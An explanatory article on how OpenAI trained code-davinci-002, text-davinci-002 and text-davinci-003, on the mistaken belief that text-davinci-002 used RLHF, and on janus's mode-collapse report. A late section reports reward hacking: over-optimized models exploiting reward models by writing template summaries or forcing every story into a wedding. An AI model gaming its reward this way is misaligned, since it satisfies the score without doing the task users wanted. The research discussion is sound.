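# The GPT-3.5 models code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003: how each was trained and what each training stage changed

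## Background: GPT-3, code training and learning from human ratings, up to January 2022

code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are large language models to which the American company OpenAI sold access in 2022. Despite the near-identical names, OpenAI trained the three in different ways, and for most of that year it did not tell users which method had produced which model. The question is how each came about, and which of its abilities and habits go back to which stage of its training.

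OpenAI disclosed more about the methods themselves. Between 2020 and early 2022, it published accounts of how it trained a text predictor on a large part of the web, trained such predictors further on code, and used human judgements to make them follow instructions.

### Pretraining and the model called davinci

Language models of this type read and write tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a run of spaces. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining runs the model over an enormous corpus and adjusts its parameters (the numerical weights inside the network) to lower the average of

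−log p(next token | preceding tokens).

This loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. No human judges any output at this stage. A model with only this training is a base model, and it continues a prompt much as a web page or book might.

To generate text, a program draws one token from the computed probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. The user can narrow or widen the draw through a setting called temperature, T. If the network gives token i a score z_i, the probability of drawing that token is

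p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

At temperature T = 1, the program draws each token with the probability the model learned for it. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and at T = 0 the program always picks the most likely one.

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread across options. For options with probabilities P_i, it is H = −Σ P_i log₂ P_i, in bits. Two equally likely options give 1 bit, a 90–10 split gives about 0.47, and certainty gives 0. A low temperature reduces entropy during sampling. Training can also reduce it by changing the scores, so the distribution is narrower even at T = 1. Researchers call it mode collapse when a tuned model puts most of its probability on a few answers where its base model spread it over many.

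*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. A filtered crawl of the web supplied 60% of the training mix, a collection of linked web pages 22%, two book corpora 16% and English Wikipedia most of the rest. The mix had no separate code corpus. OpenAI sold GPT-3 in several sizes, named in alphabetical order from smallest to largest. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gives their approximate parameter counts as 350 million for ada, 1.3 billion for babbage, 6.7 billion for curie and 175 billion for davinci.

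GPT-3 surprised people with its in-context learning, the ability to do a task from an instruction or a few examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Brown and colleagues measured 64.3% with an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, adding examples raised accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%, partly because they showed that the answer should be exactly one word. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension, including ANLI, RACE and QuAC.

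In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The technique puts worked examples in the prompt that write out the intermediate steps before the answer. With eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, beat a fine-tuned GPT-3 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Chain-of-thought prompting does not alter the model, so a base model may have an ability that shows up only under the right prompt. Comparing a base model with a tuned one on instructions alone therefore risks crediting the tuning with an ability the base model already had.

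### The first Codex

GPT-3 could write simple programs, although OpenAI had not set out to train it for that. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, which they made by taking GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters and continuing next-token training on Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories. The filtered data came to 159 GB, and training ran for 100 billion tokens. GPT-3's tokenizer encodes indentation inefficiently, so they added tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths, which cut the number of tokens needed for code by about 30%.

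"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" tested Codex on HumanEval, a new set of 164 programming problems with unit tests. A solution counts only if it passes the tests. For each problem, the paper estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would pass as 1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k), where c is the number that passed out of 200 samples and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one sample per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems, while GPT models without the code training solved close to none. With 100 samples per problem, Codex solved 70.2%.

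The best sampling temperature depended on how many attempts the model was allowed. For a model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 when at least one of 100 samples had to succeed, because a higher temperature produces more varied attempts. This variety is useful in practice, which is one reason it matters whether later tuning removes it.

Chen and colleagues expected language pretraining to help with code, but starting from GPT gave no better final performance than starting from scratch, although training converged faster. They guessed that the code dataset was so large that the pretraining made no difference to the final result. This complicates the view that code training adds to a model's language ability. These results all concern writing Python, and don't show whether training on code helps a model reason in English.

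OpenAI's customers used descendants of the published Codex through the API, rather than the published model itself, and OpenAI did not document the training of these descendants in the same detail. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, an outside comparison from February 2022, included the API model code-davinci-001 but noted that its training data was unknown and that overlap with the test set could not be ruled out. code-davinci-002 came later and differed from these models in being pretrained on text and code together.

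### Demonstrations, comparisons and PPO

A base model continues the text it is given, and the continuation is often not what the user wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, reports that GPT-3, when instructed in French to write a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, produced several more story prompts. The paper describes a three-step remedy, and the confusion over the 2022 models is about which of those steps OpenAI applied to which model.

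The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors, called labelers, wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers, using the same loss as in pretraining. Training ran for 16 passes over the data because labelers preferred the answers that longer training produced, even though the loss on held-out examples began to rise after the first pass.

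For the second step labelers compared answers instead of writing them. On some 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers, they ranked between 4 and 9 model responses per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a network of 6 billion parameters that takes a prompt x and a response and returns a single number r. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

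The difference between the two scores represents the log-odds that a labeler will prefer the first response. If the scores are equal, the implied chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the implied chance that it is preferred is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. In a cross-validation test, these models picked the preferred response 72.4% of the time for labelers whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of the time for other labelers. The labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so there was little room for improvement.

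Before ranking the responses, labelers also rated each one's overall quality from 1 to 7. The reward model learned only from the rankings, and Ouyang and colleagues used the ratings to evaluate the finished models. FeedME, the method behind text-davinci-002, uses the same scale to select training data, and trains a model to imitate human demonstrations and model samples rated 7 out of 7. The paper does not describe FeedME, but its list of open questions includes "simpler behavior cloning methods" on a subset of the comparison data, meaning supervised imitation of selected responses without reinforcement learning.

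The last step is reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model receives one of about 31,000 customer prompts and writes a response, and the reward model scores it. PPO raises the probability of responses that score better than a second network predicted and lowers the probability of those that score worse, with a limit on how far any one update can go. Unlike SFT, it needs no target text, because the model learns from its own samples. For a response y the quantity to maximize is

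r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)],

where π_RL is the model in training and π_SFT the supervised model from which it started. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, hence the name KL penalty. It makes drifting away from the supervised model costly, and OpenAI included it to limit over-optimization, in which a model finds text that scores well with the reward model without being any better.

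The penalty is weak at the paper's β of 0.02. At the objective's optimum, π_RL(y | x) is proportional to π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). If one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, labelers would prefer it about 52.5% of the time, but at the optimum that difference multiplies its relative probability by e⁵, or about 148. A real training run stops well short of this optimum, and OpenAI's lasted 256,000 episodes. Still, the formula helps explain why people would suspect reinforcement learning when a tuned model keeps giving the same answer.

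An optional term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text. The variant with this term is called PPO-ptx. Tuning took far less computation than pretraining. The 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO-ptx took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

### Results and the alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labelers chose InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. SFT alone did better than the prompted GPT-3, and PPO did better than SFT. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the tuned models' answers contained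 made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Preference ratings measure only part of what a model can do, though, and the PPO models got worse on several public benchmarks. The paper calls this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability elsewhere caused by training a model to follow its users' intentions. The table gives some of the scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with entropy figures from the same tests. Few-shot prompts include examples, and zero-shot prompts do not.

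| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension, few-shot (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over passages, few-shot (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choice of endings, few-shot (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
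| Winogender, no instruction (entropy, bits) | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| CrowS-Pairs, no instruction (entropy, bits) | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |

Plain PPO lowered scores most on reading comprehension and translation, and adding the pretraining term recovered much of the loss. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, scores did not fully recover even when Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also contributed to the losses. On DROP without examples, the SFT model had already lost most of what the PPO model lost.

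The entropy rows are more surprising given what came later. Winogender and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias by offering two versions of a sentence that differ, for instance, in a pronoun. Entropy measures how evenly the model divides its probability between them. The SFT model divides it least evenly of the four. PPO-ptx is level with GPT-3 here, although it too divided its probability less evenly when the prompt asked for respectful, unbiased language.

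The columns are not successive stages of one model. The SFT model in the table went through the demonstrations 16 times. The PPO models started from a separate supervised model, which went through them only twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in, and the table has no scores for that model. We therefore cannot tell from the figures what PPO added. A forced choice between two sentences is also a poor guide to how varied a model's free writing is. The figures do show that supervised tuning can make a model much more concentrated without reinforcement learning.

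OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for models trained in different ways. In the InstructGPT paper, it means the PPO-ptx models unless the text specifies otherwise. But the first model OpenAI offered under that name, in an API beta in early 2021, was trained only by supervised learning on demonstrations. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API. Customers could not tell from the name how a given model had been trained.

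## How users came to believe that text-davinci-002 was trained by reinforcement learning, January to October 2022

OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a newer base model than GPT-3, and tuned it with FeedME, a supervised training method. By the autumn of 2022, however, many researchers thought it was GPT-3 tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI contributed to the mistake by announcing the model as a version of GPT-3. Users inferred the use of RLHF from a name, a paper and a blog post that seemed related.

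### The order of the releases

OpenAI first offered an instruction-following model in January 2021, as a beta called davinci-instruct-beta. Customers could try it in the Playground, OpenAI's web interface, and OpenAI later used their prompts in the research for the InstructGPT paper. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made its instruction-following models the default on the API. The largest of them was text-davinci-001.

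code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 came out together on 15 March 2022, when OpenAI announced new versions of GPT-3 and Codex. The announcement was about features. Earlier models could only add text at the end of a prompt, whereas these two could also fill a gap, given the text on either side of it. Two further models, text-davinci-edit-001 and code-davinci-edit-001, rewrote a passage according to an instruction. OpenAI charged the same for code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 as for earlier davinci versions, while the two edit models were free to use for the time being. It did not explain how it had trained any of the four.

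| Model | On the API from | OpenAI's description at the time |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 | beta version of InstructGPT |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | InstructGPT, the new default |
| code-davinci-002 | 15 March 2022 | latest version of Codex |
| text-davinci-002 | 15 March 2022 | latest version of GPT-3 |

The "created" times in the API's list of models are a poor guide to these dates. GPTProject's *模型* ("Models"), a Chinese-language notebook of API examples, includes a copy of the list. It gives 13 April 2022 for text-davinci-002, four weeks after the announcement, and 7 April 2022 for davinci, a model from 2020. The times for davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-001 and the smaller GPT-3 models fall within the same two hours as davinci's, which suggests that OpenAI re-registered all of these models in bulk.

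Some older entries fit OpenAI's account better. A snapshot called if-davinci-v2 dates from 15 January 2021, and one called text-davinci:001 dates from 11 January 2022, about two weeks before the default changed. Another, davinci-instruct-beta:2.0.0, dates from August 2021, so OpenAI may have changed the model behind that name during the beta.

### One name for different training methods

The belief that text-davinci-002 was trained by reinforcement learning goes back to OpenAI's post of 27 January 2022. In it, OpenAI presented the results of the InstructGPT paper, called RLHF its core technique, and described the demonstrations, the reward model and PPO. It also announced that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default on the API. Anyone who read only the main text would conclude that customers were getting a model trained with PPO.

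OpenAI partly corrected this in a footnote. It wrote that the deployed models were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data using a "similar but slightly different training method" that it would describe in a forthcoming publication.

A second clue was a footnote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI wrote that the InstructGPT models had been in beta for more than a year, but the footnote made clear that the beta versions were not the paper's PPO models.

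"Slightly different" was an understatement, because FeedME has no reinforcement learning step. A reader in January 2022 could not have known this from the footnote, and might reasonably have imagined a variation on PPO, such as the pretraining term that the paper had added.

The promised publication does not seem to have appeared. In June 2026, the footnote still listed it as forthcoming, with no link. When OpenAI replaced its older instruction models with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, it said only that the new model's training was similar to that of the earlier ones and, The Decoder reported, referred readers to the January 2022 announcement for more. The nearest thing to a description of FeedME is a brief entry in the model index, a documentation page that OpenAI published months after it released the models.

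Press coverage spread the main text more widely than the footnote. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), published on the day of the announcement, reported that people had annotated and rated the model's responses and that the model was now the API's default. That description fits both FeedME and RLHF. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) described InstructGPT as OpenAI's new default and specified RLHF as the training method.

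"InstructGPT" thus meant PPO models in the paper and any instruction-following model on the API. A user could reason that text-davinci-002 was an InstructGPT model, that OpenAI trained InstructGPT models with RLHF, and that it therefore trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise is true only in the API's sense of the word and the second only in the paper's.

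The footnote could not have settled how text-davinci-002 was trained, because OpenAI wrote it nearly seven weeks before that model came out, about the models then on the API. Users applied the January description to the March model because its name continued the series. OpenAI's publicity encouraged this. A Weights & Biases notice dated 8 April, *New Versions of GPT-3 and Codex via the OpenAI API*, relayed an OpenAI text that announced the new versions and the new default together. The text credited the default models to OpenAI's alignment research and invited readers to learn more about it.

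### A new base model under an old name

Users had a simpler reason for their mistake about the base model, which was to believe that text-davinci-002 was a tuned version of davinci. They knew text-davinci-002 as a GPT-3 model, and davinci was the large GPT-3 base model they knew. OpenAI did not make the name GPT-3.5 public until it published the model index.

code-davinci-002 was the base model for text-davinci-002, but their names made this harder to see, because they suggested that the two models were successors to code-davinci-001 and text-davinci-001 respectively. Both new models gained the ability to fill gaps in text on the same day, which is consistent with a common origin, but OpenAI did not give that as the reason. It said that it had first developed the feature with Codex in mind, because programmers often add code in the middle of a file.

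In the forum thread under OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, one user noted that text-davinci-002 handled information from after the start of the Covid pandemic well, while text-davinci-001 did not, and asked whether the new model still had 175 billion parameters. Someone who was apparently a member of staff confirmed that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on additional data from as late as June 2021, but declined to give the exact size of the dataset and did not mention the number of parameters. Another user asked whether there was a paper or blog post on how OpenAI had done this, and received no visible answer.

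The June 2021 date gave careful readers reason to suspect that text-davinci-002 was more than a tuned version of davinci. In its January post, OpenAI had written that its tuning procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, and so had a limited ability to teach a model anything new. The post described tuning as a way to "unlock" what GPT-3 could already do. By that reasoning, broad knowledge of the pandemic had to come from further pretraining. But readers could not tell from the date alone whether OpenAI had continued training davinci or started afresh, or that the new corpus mixed text and code.

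The two errors compounded each other. An experimenter who wanted to know what RLHF does might compare davinci with text-davinci-002 and attribute every difference to reinforcement learning. But the two models differ in their pretraining data, including the amount of code and how recent the text is, and text-davinci-002 was tuned without reinforcement learning. The right baseline, code-davinci-002, was available at the time, but OpenAI presented it as a tool for programmers, so someone interested in prose or reasoning had little reason to use it.

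### How research papers labelled the model

Some of the best-known results obtained with text-davinci-002 come from zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning without worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

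Kojima and colleagues ran most of these experiments in April and May 2022, within weeks of the model's release. They called text-davinci-002 an InstructGPT model, cited the InstructGPT paper as its source and grouped it with the 001 models. They did not write that OpenAI had trained it with PPO, but a reader who followed the citation would find a description of PPO training.

In a footnote citing OpenAI's documentation, Kojima and colleagues wrote that text-davinci-002 differed from the 001 models in the fine-tuning data collected from the API, which ran to June 2021 for text-davinci-002 and to October 2019 for the others. This cannot be right, because GPT-3 dates from 2020 and no customer could have sent it prompts in 2019. The dates are almost certainly those of the latest pretraining text, which would also fit the forum reply about Covid. Kojima and colleagues had mistaken evidence of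 a new base model for a difference in fine-tuning.

The misreading affected one part of their study, the test of how the method depends on model size. They compared text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-002 as four sizes of one family, although they also tested text-davinci-001. text-davinci-002 is larger than the other three, but it also has a different base model, pretrained partly on code, so a jump in accuracy at that point cannot be attributed to size alone.

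Their main finding does not depend on this comparison, because the same prompt raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) were more cautious in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*. They too placed text-davinci-002 in OpenAI's Instruct series and cited the InstructGPT paper, but added that "we do not know the exact training details" of this release. They did describe the training data of text-davinci-001, a mixture of prompts from API customers and from labelers. They saw no obvious difference in quality between the two models' summaries, and chose text-davinci-002 as the best prompt-based model available.

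Goyal and colleagues did not know whether OpenAI had trained the model on the articles and summaries in the standard test sets, so they collected 100 new articles each from CNN and the BBC, published between March and June 2022. For each article, three annotators chose the best and worst of three summaries, one from text-davinci-002 and two from models fine-tuned on summarization data. The annotators strongly preferred the text-davinci-002 summaries, even though on standard test sets the model scored about 7 points lower on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary. This finding does not depend on how text-davinci-002 was trained. The paper also called the model a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, although OpenAI had not confirmed that size when asked on its forum.

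Neither paper tried to explain what RLHF does, so the wrong label did little damage to its main result. But it misled others who took it as evidence of what caused the model's abilities. A reader who knew InstructGPT as the name of the PPO models, and saw that adding a single phrase to the prompt raised an "InstructGPT" model's accuracy by 61 percentage points, could easily credit the model's reasoning to reinforcement learning.

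### OpenAI's statement of August 2022

In August 2022, OpenAI seemed to confirm that text-davinci-002 was trained by reinforcement learning. In a plan for its alignment research, it called reinforcement learning from human feedback "our main technique for aligning our deployed language models today". It also described InstructGPT as a class of models derived from pretrained models such as GPT-3, and wrote that its API customers on average preferred them to the pretrained ones.

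The description "RL from human feedback" is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI disclosed later. At the time, text-davinci-002 had been on the API for five months, and its successor text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with PPO, would not be released for another three. The description was wrong for text-davinci-002 in the narrow sense that the InstructGPT paper had made standard, although a looser sense, meaning any training on human judgements, can include FeedME. OpenAI did not specify which sense it meant, and readers had good reason to assume the one in the paper.

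In the same part of the plan, OpenAI wrote that some customers found InstructGPT's responses much less creative than those of the pretrained models, which OpenAI had not noticed when it ran InstructGPT on public benchmarks. OpenAI's own account of its deployed models now included both the supposed training method and a loss of variety. This made it easy to conclude that the method caused the loss, as a report on mode collapse in text-davinci-002 did in November 2022.

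## The mode collapse report of November 2022 and its correction

janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse* on 8 November 2022 under the original title "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". janus borrowed the term "mode collapse" from work on generative adversarial networks, image generators that often end up producing only a few kinds of picture. Eleven days later, janus withdrew the claim about RLHF because OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way, but this did not affect the post's observations of the model's behavior.

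### Near-identical answers and a story that kept ending early

The first example in *Mysteries of mode collapse* is a deliberately odd question, "Are bugs real?". janus sampled several answers at temperature 1. davinci's answers varied, while text-davinci-002 kept giving nearly the same one, that there is no one definitive answer. It gave almost the same text in response to "Are AIs real?" and many similar questions.

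The token probabilities explain why. text-davinci-002 frequently gave a probability of more than 99% to the token that came next. A model that gives 99% to each of 20 tokens in a row will produce that exact sequence 82% of the time, compared with about once in a million attempts at 50% per token. janus also plotted the probabilities of whole sequences and found that, after a first line break, text-davinci-002 had more than a 50% chance of continuing with two more line breaks and the words "There is no".

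The examples make text-davinci-002 look more one-sided than it was. When a reader gave it only the question, the model assigned a probability of about 38% to "Yes" as the first word, about 12% to the start of "Bugs are real", and about 36% to "There", which usually led to some version of "there is no simple answer". When the reader asked for a clear and concise reply, the model answered directly more than 95% of the time.

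Janus first suspected overfitting. The tuning data probably contained tactful answers to controversial questions, and a question about whether bugs are real might resemble those questions enough to trigger the same reply. This explanation seemed less adequate after an experiment with greentexts, terse first-person stories narrated by "anon" and posted on the message board 4chan.

janus asked text-davinci-002 for a greentext about a lawyer hired by LaMDA, a Google chatbot, through Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who had claimed that it was sentient. In nearly every version, anon left when the story had barely started. janus then restarted the story from a slightly later point and got essentially the same endings, with Google employees who were "disappointed", "relieved" or, once, "crestfallen".

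OpenAI's tuning data probably didn't include many greentexts about chatbots with lawyers, let alone ones that end in an anticlimax. janus concluded that mode collapse carries over to kinds of text far from the tuning data. This is reasonable, but it rests on one story premise, and janus could not inspect the tuning data.

The experiment also led janus to think that, after tuning, the model seemed more like an agent pursuing a goal than a simulator of possible texts, though janus added that the significance was unclear. A base model's prompt leaves many facts open, so each sample can fill them in differently and lead to a different story, whereas text-davinci-002 often gave almost no probability to continuations that were consistent with the prompt, including accurate and harmless ones.

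### Random numbers, dice and a Python prompt

In a cleaner test, janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and supplied the beginning of the answer, "Ok, the integer is", so that the model's probabilities for each number could be read from the next token without drawing samples. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. text-davinci-002 favored 97 much more strongly than davinci favored 42, and its ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's.

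With other prompts, text-davinci-002 usually gave its top number a probability between 10% and 70%, and that number was usually 97, 33 or 42. An even spread over the 101 integers would give each about 1%, for an entropy of 6.7 bits. If one number has 70%, the entropy cannot exceed 2.9 bits. Small changes in wording usually left the top number in place but could reorder the rest, while an entirely different prompt often changed the top number. davinci's preferences hardly moved with small changes in wording. Both models spread their probability more evenly when the prompt asked for a random number.

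People are poor at making up random numbers, so a model that accurately predicts what a person would write should also favour some numbers. To rule out this explanation for the bias, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the result of a fair die. With these prompts, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number on the die. A reader who reran the test with a six-sided die found that the model assigned a probability of more than 73% to a six, which should come up 17% of the time.

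One prompt did produce a fairly flat distribution. When janus wrote the request as a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002's probabilities were more even than davinci's. Putting the same code inside a chat worked much less well. Tuning had therefore not removed the model's ability to represent an even distribution, but whether it produced one depended largely on the prompt.

Mode collapse depended on the prompt in other cases too. janus found it very likely when the prompt was a question or an instruction, which resemble the tuning data, or when the model could copy earlier text. For instance, when given a passage with a summary, text-davinci-002 repeated the summary almost word for word, but davinci did not. Other prompts produced varied completions, though these still had more high-probability tokens than davinci's typically did.

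Examples in the prompt could also help. Riley Goodside, known for his experiments with prompts, had posted GPT-3's descriptions of letters of the alphabet. The descriptions rearranged the same few elements, rectangles, straight lines and curves, and bore little relation to the letters. janus recognized the style as text-davinci-002's. The same model gave fairly accurate descriptions when the examples in its prompt described each letter in a different way.

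Most of these comparisons use davinci as the baseline, which was the wrong model. janus suspected this and wrote in a footnote that text-davinci-002 was more likely built on code-davinci-002. The footnote adds that code-davinci-002's random numbers were typically very similar to davinci's and apparently unrelated to text-davinci-002's. With the Python prompt, code-davinci-002 did better than both davinci and text-davinci-002. The change in random numbers therefore probably came from tuning, not from the newer pretraining. janus reported no such check for the question about bugs or the greentext, so the evidence that tuning caused those changes is weaker.

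### Why a lower temperature does not explain it

Some people who heard about these results asked janus whether tuning had merely had the same effect as lowering the temperature. If so, users could undo it by raising the temperature. Changing the temperature multiplies every gap between the tokens' scores by the same factor and never changes the tokens' ranking.

janus tested the idea on the question about bugs. At a temperature of 1.4, the answers changed little. At 1.9, they soon turned into word salad, but until the first nonsensical token came up, the model was still following its usual template. Raising the temperature had made nonsense likely before it made sensible alternatives likely.

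An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives 99% to one token, 0.5% to a sensible alternative, and the remaining 0.5% in equal shares to 1,000 nonsensical tokens. At temperature 1.9, the sensible alternative rises only to 2.3%, while the nonsensical tokens together reach 61%. Each nonsensical token is still very unlikely, but there are so many that the model soon samples one, and the text rarely becomes coherent again.

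The incoherent text at temperature 1.9 is evidence that tuning did more than multiply all the base model's scores by some factor k. If it had done only that, sampling at temperature k would reproduce the base model's distribution, and the text would be coherent. Since the text had already broken down at 1.9, k would have to be smaller than 1.9. A factor that small could not turn an open choice into near certainty. If a tuned model gives 99% to one of two options, the base model would already have given it more than 91%.

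The random numbers support the same conclusion, since changing the temperature could not move the top choice from 42 to 97. janus also considered removing the most likely tokens and rescaling the rest. This might work in particular cases, but some tokens ought to be nearly certain, such as the second half of a word the model has begun. Undoing the collapse would require knowing which high probabilities were justified, which depends on the meaning of the text.

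A reader objected that a simple learned habit could still explain much of this. During tuning, the model may learn to give, wherever possible, the answer it would have given at temperature 0, since that answer is the most likely to be correct or reasonable. This habit would carry over to unfamiliar prompts such as the greentext, so seeing it there need not mean that the model works in a fundamentally different way. The reader accepted that tuning must do something a little more sophisticated than scale up every score. The objection therefore weakens janus's larger claims about agents and simulators more than the finding that temperature alone is not enough.

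### Attractors

The model's behavior over many tokens and across different prompts most persuaded janus that a lower temperature was not the explanation. janus described this behavior using the idea of an attractor from dynamical systems. An attractor is a state that a system reliably returns to after a disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. For a language model, the system's path is the text as it grows token by token, and a disturbance is an edit to the text so far.

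janus began with text-davinci-002's temperature-0 answer to a variation of the question about bugs. It ended by leaving it to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. janus then changed a word in the first sentence and let the model continue from there. The new text fitted the changed word and ended almost as before. For a bigger disturbance, janus made the second sentence suggest that people who think bugs are real "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". This time, the final sentence matched the original word for word.

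The model reached a different ending, that bugs are probably real, only after further edits. Even then, it gave high probabilities to most of its tokens. In general, the text departed from the template only long enough to make sense of the edit, and then returned to it.

Low temperature alone would make a model repeat itself when given the same prompt, but it would not obviously bring different texts back to the same sentence. The most important comparison here is with the base model, in which janus reported finding no corresponding attractors, even at low temperatures. The demonstration itself is less conclusive because the edits described above kept the opening claim that there is no one answer. Any model may well end an answer that begins this way by leaving the matter to the reader.

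### Two models over-optimized by reinforcement learning

The post also describes two cases in which OpenAI actually had used reinforcement learning, and in both the model had learned to exploit its reward. In the first, from earlier research on summarization, OpenAI had trained a reward model on human judgements of summaries, then deliberately over-optimized a summarizer against it. The summarizer wrote every summary to a very specific template, with misspellings such as "postponees" and an apparently new word, "thoghtwise". janus remarked that the template still worked well for compressing posts from an advice forum.

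The second case is an anecdote that janus got from Paul Christiano. While Christiano worked at OpenAI, the team accidentally over-optimized a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Every story the model continued ended up at a wedding party, evidently because nothing scored higher. The story usually got there by a reasonable route, but at least once the model broke it off, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

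janus drew a contrast with text-davinci-002, which had different attractors for different prompts, whereas the wedding party drew in every prompt the team tried, all of them from a collection of fiction. janus suggested that separate attractors might merge into one as training pushes a model further towards its reward, and predicted that a model optimized even harder would insert section breaks more often. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI had not investigated the behaviour further.

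These cases show that reinforcement learning can produce extreme mode collapse when training goes too far. They are poor evidence about a model OpenAI considered fit to sell, since developers use a KL penalty and early stopping to avoid such collapse. They also include no comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised tuning from the same base model.

### The correction of 19 November

On 19 November 2022, janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which reported "evidence from multiple credible sources" that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The update also applied to text-davinci-001. The sources remained anonymous. That day janus had also found the footnote in OpenAI's January announcement.

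janus took "due to RLHF" out of the title of the original post and put the correction at the top, but left the rest as it was. Readers were to substitute "mystery method" wherever the text gave RLHF as the training method of text-davinci-002. OpenAI soon identified the method as FeedME.

janus could not remember exactly when the assumption had started to seem like a fact. For months, janus had talked to dozens of people about the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and nobody had objected. Some of them seemed likely to know how OpenAI had trained the model, and janus may have taken their silence for confirmation. In the original post, janus thanked people at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for useful discussions. The same assumption appeared in other posts and articles, and janus apologized for having helped to spread it.

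A reader who had picked out the post for wider attention on the forum LessWrong later wrote that they probably would not have done so if they had known about the mistake, although they still found the post interesting.

The false belief that text-davinci-002 was trained with reinforcement learning had seemed more plausible because of how the model behaved. A base model does best in pretraining when its probabilities are well calibrated, which janus took to mean that it should stay as uncertain as the data allows. text-davinci-002's unexplained confidence seemed to conflict with that. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high-scoring answers and tends to reduce entropy. The attractors also seemed to fit reinforcement learning, because they suggested that training had judged whole answers by their outcome instead of one token at a time.

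The argument leaves out supervised fine-tuning, which also rewards calibration, but to a much narrower set of texts. If nearly all the example answers to one kind of question begin the same way, a well-calibrated model should give that beginning a probability close to 1. High confidence is evidence for reinforcement learning only if it is more likely after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, and janus had no experiment comparing the two. The low entropy of the supervised model in the InstructGPT paper had already given some reason for doubt.

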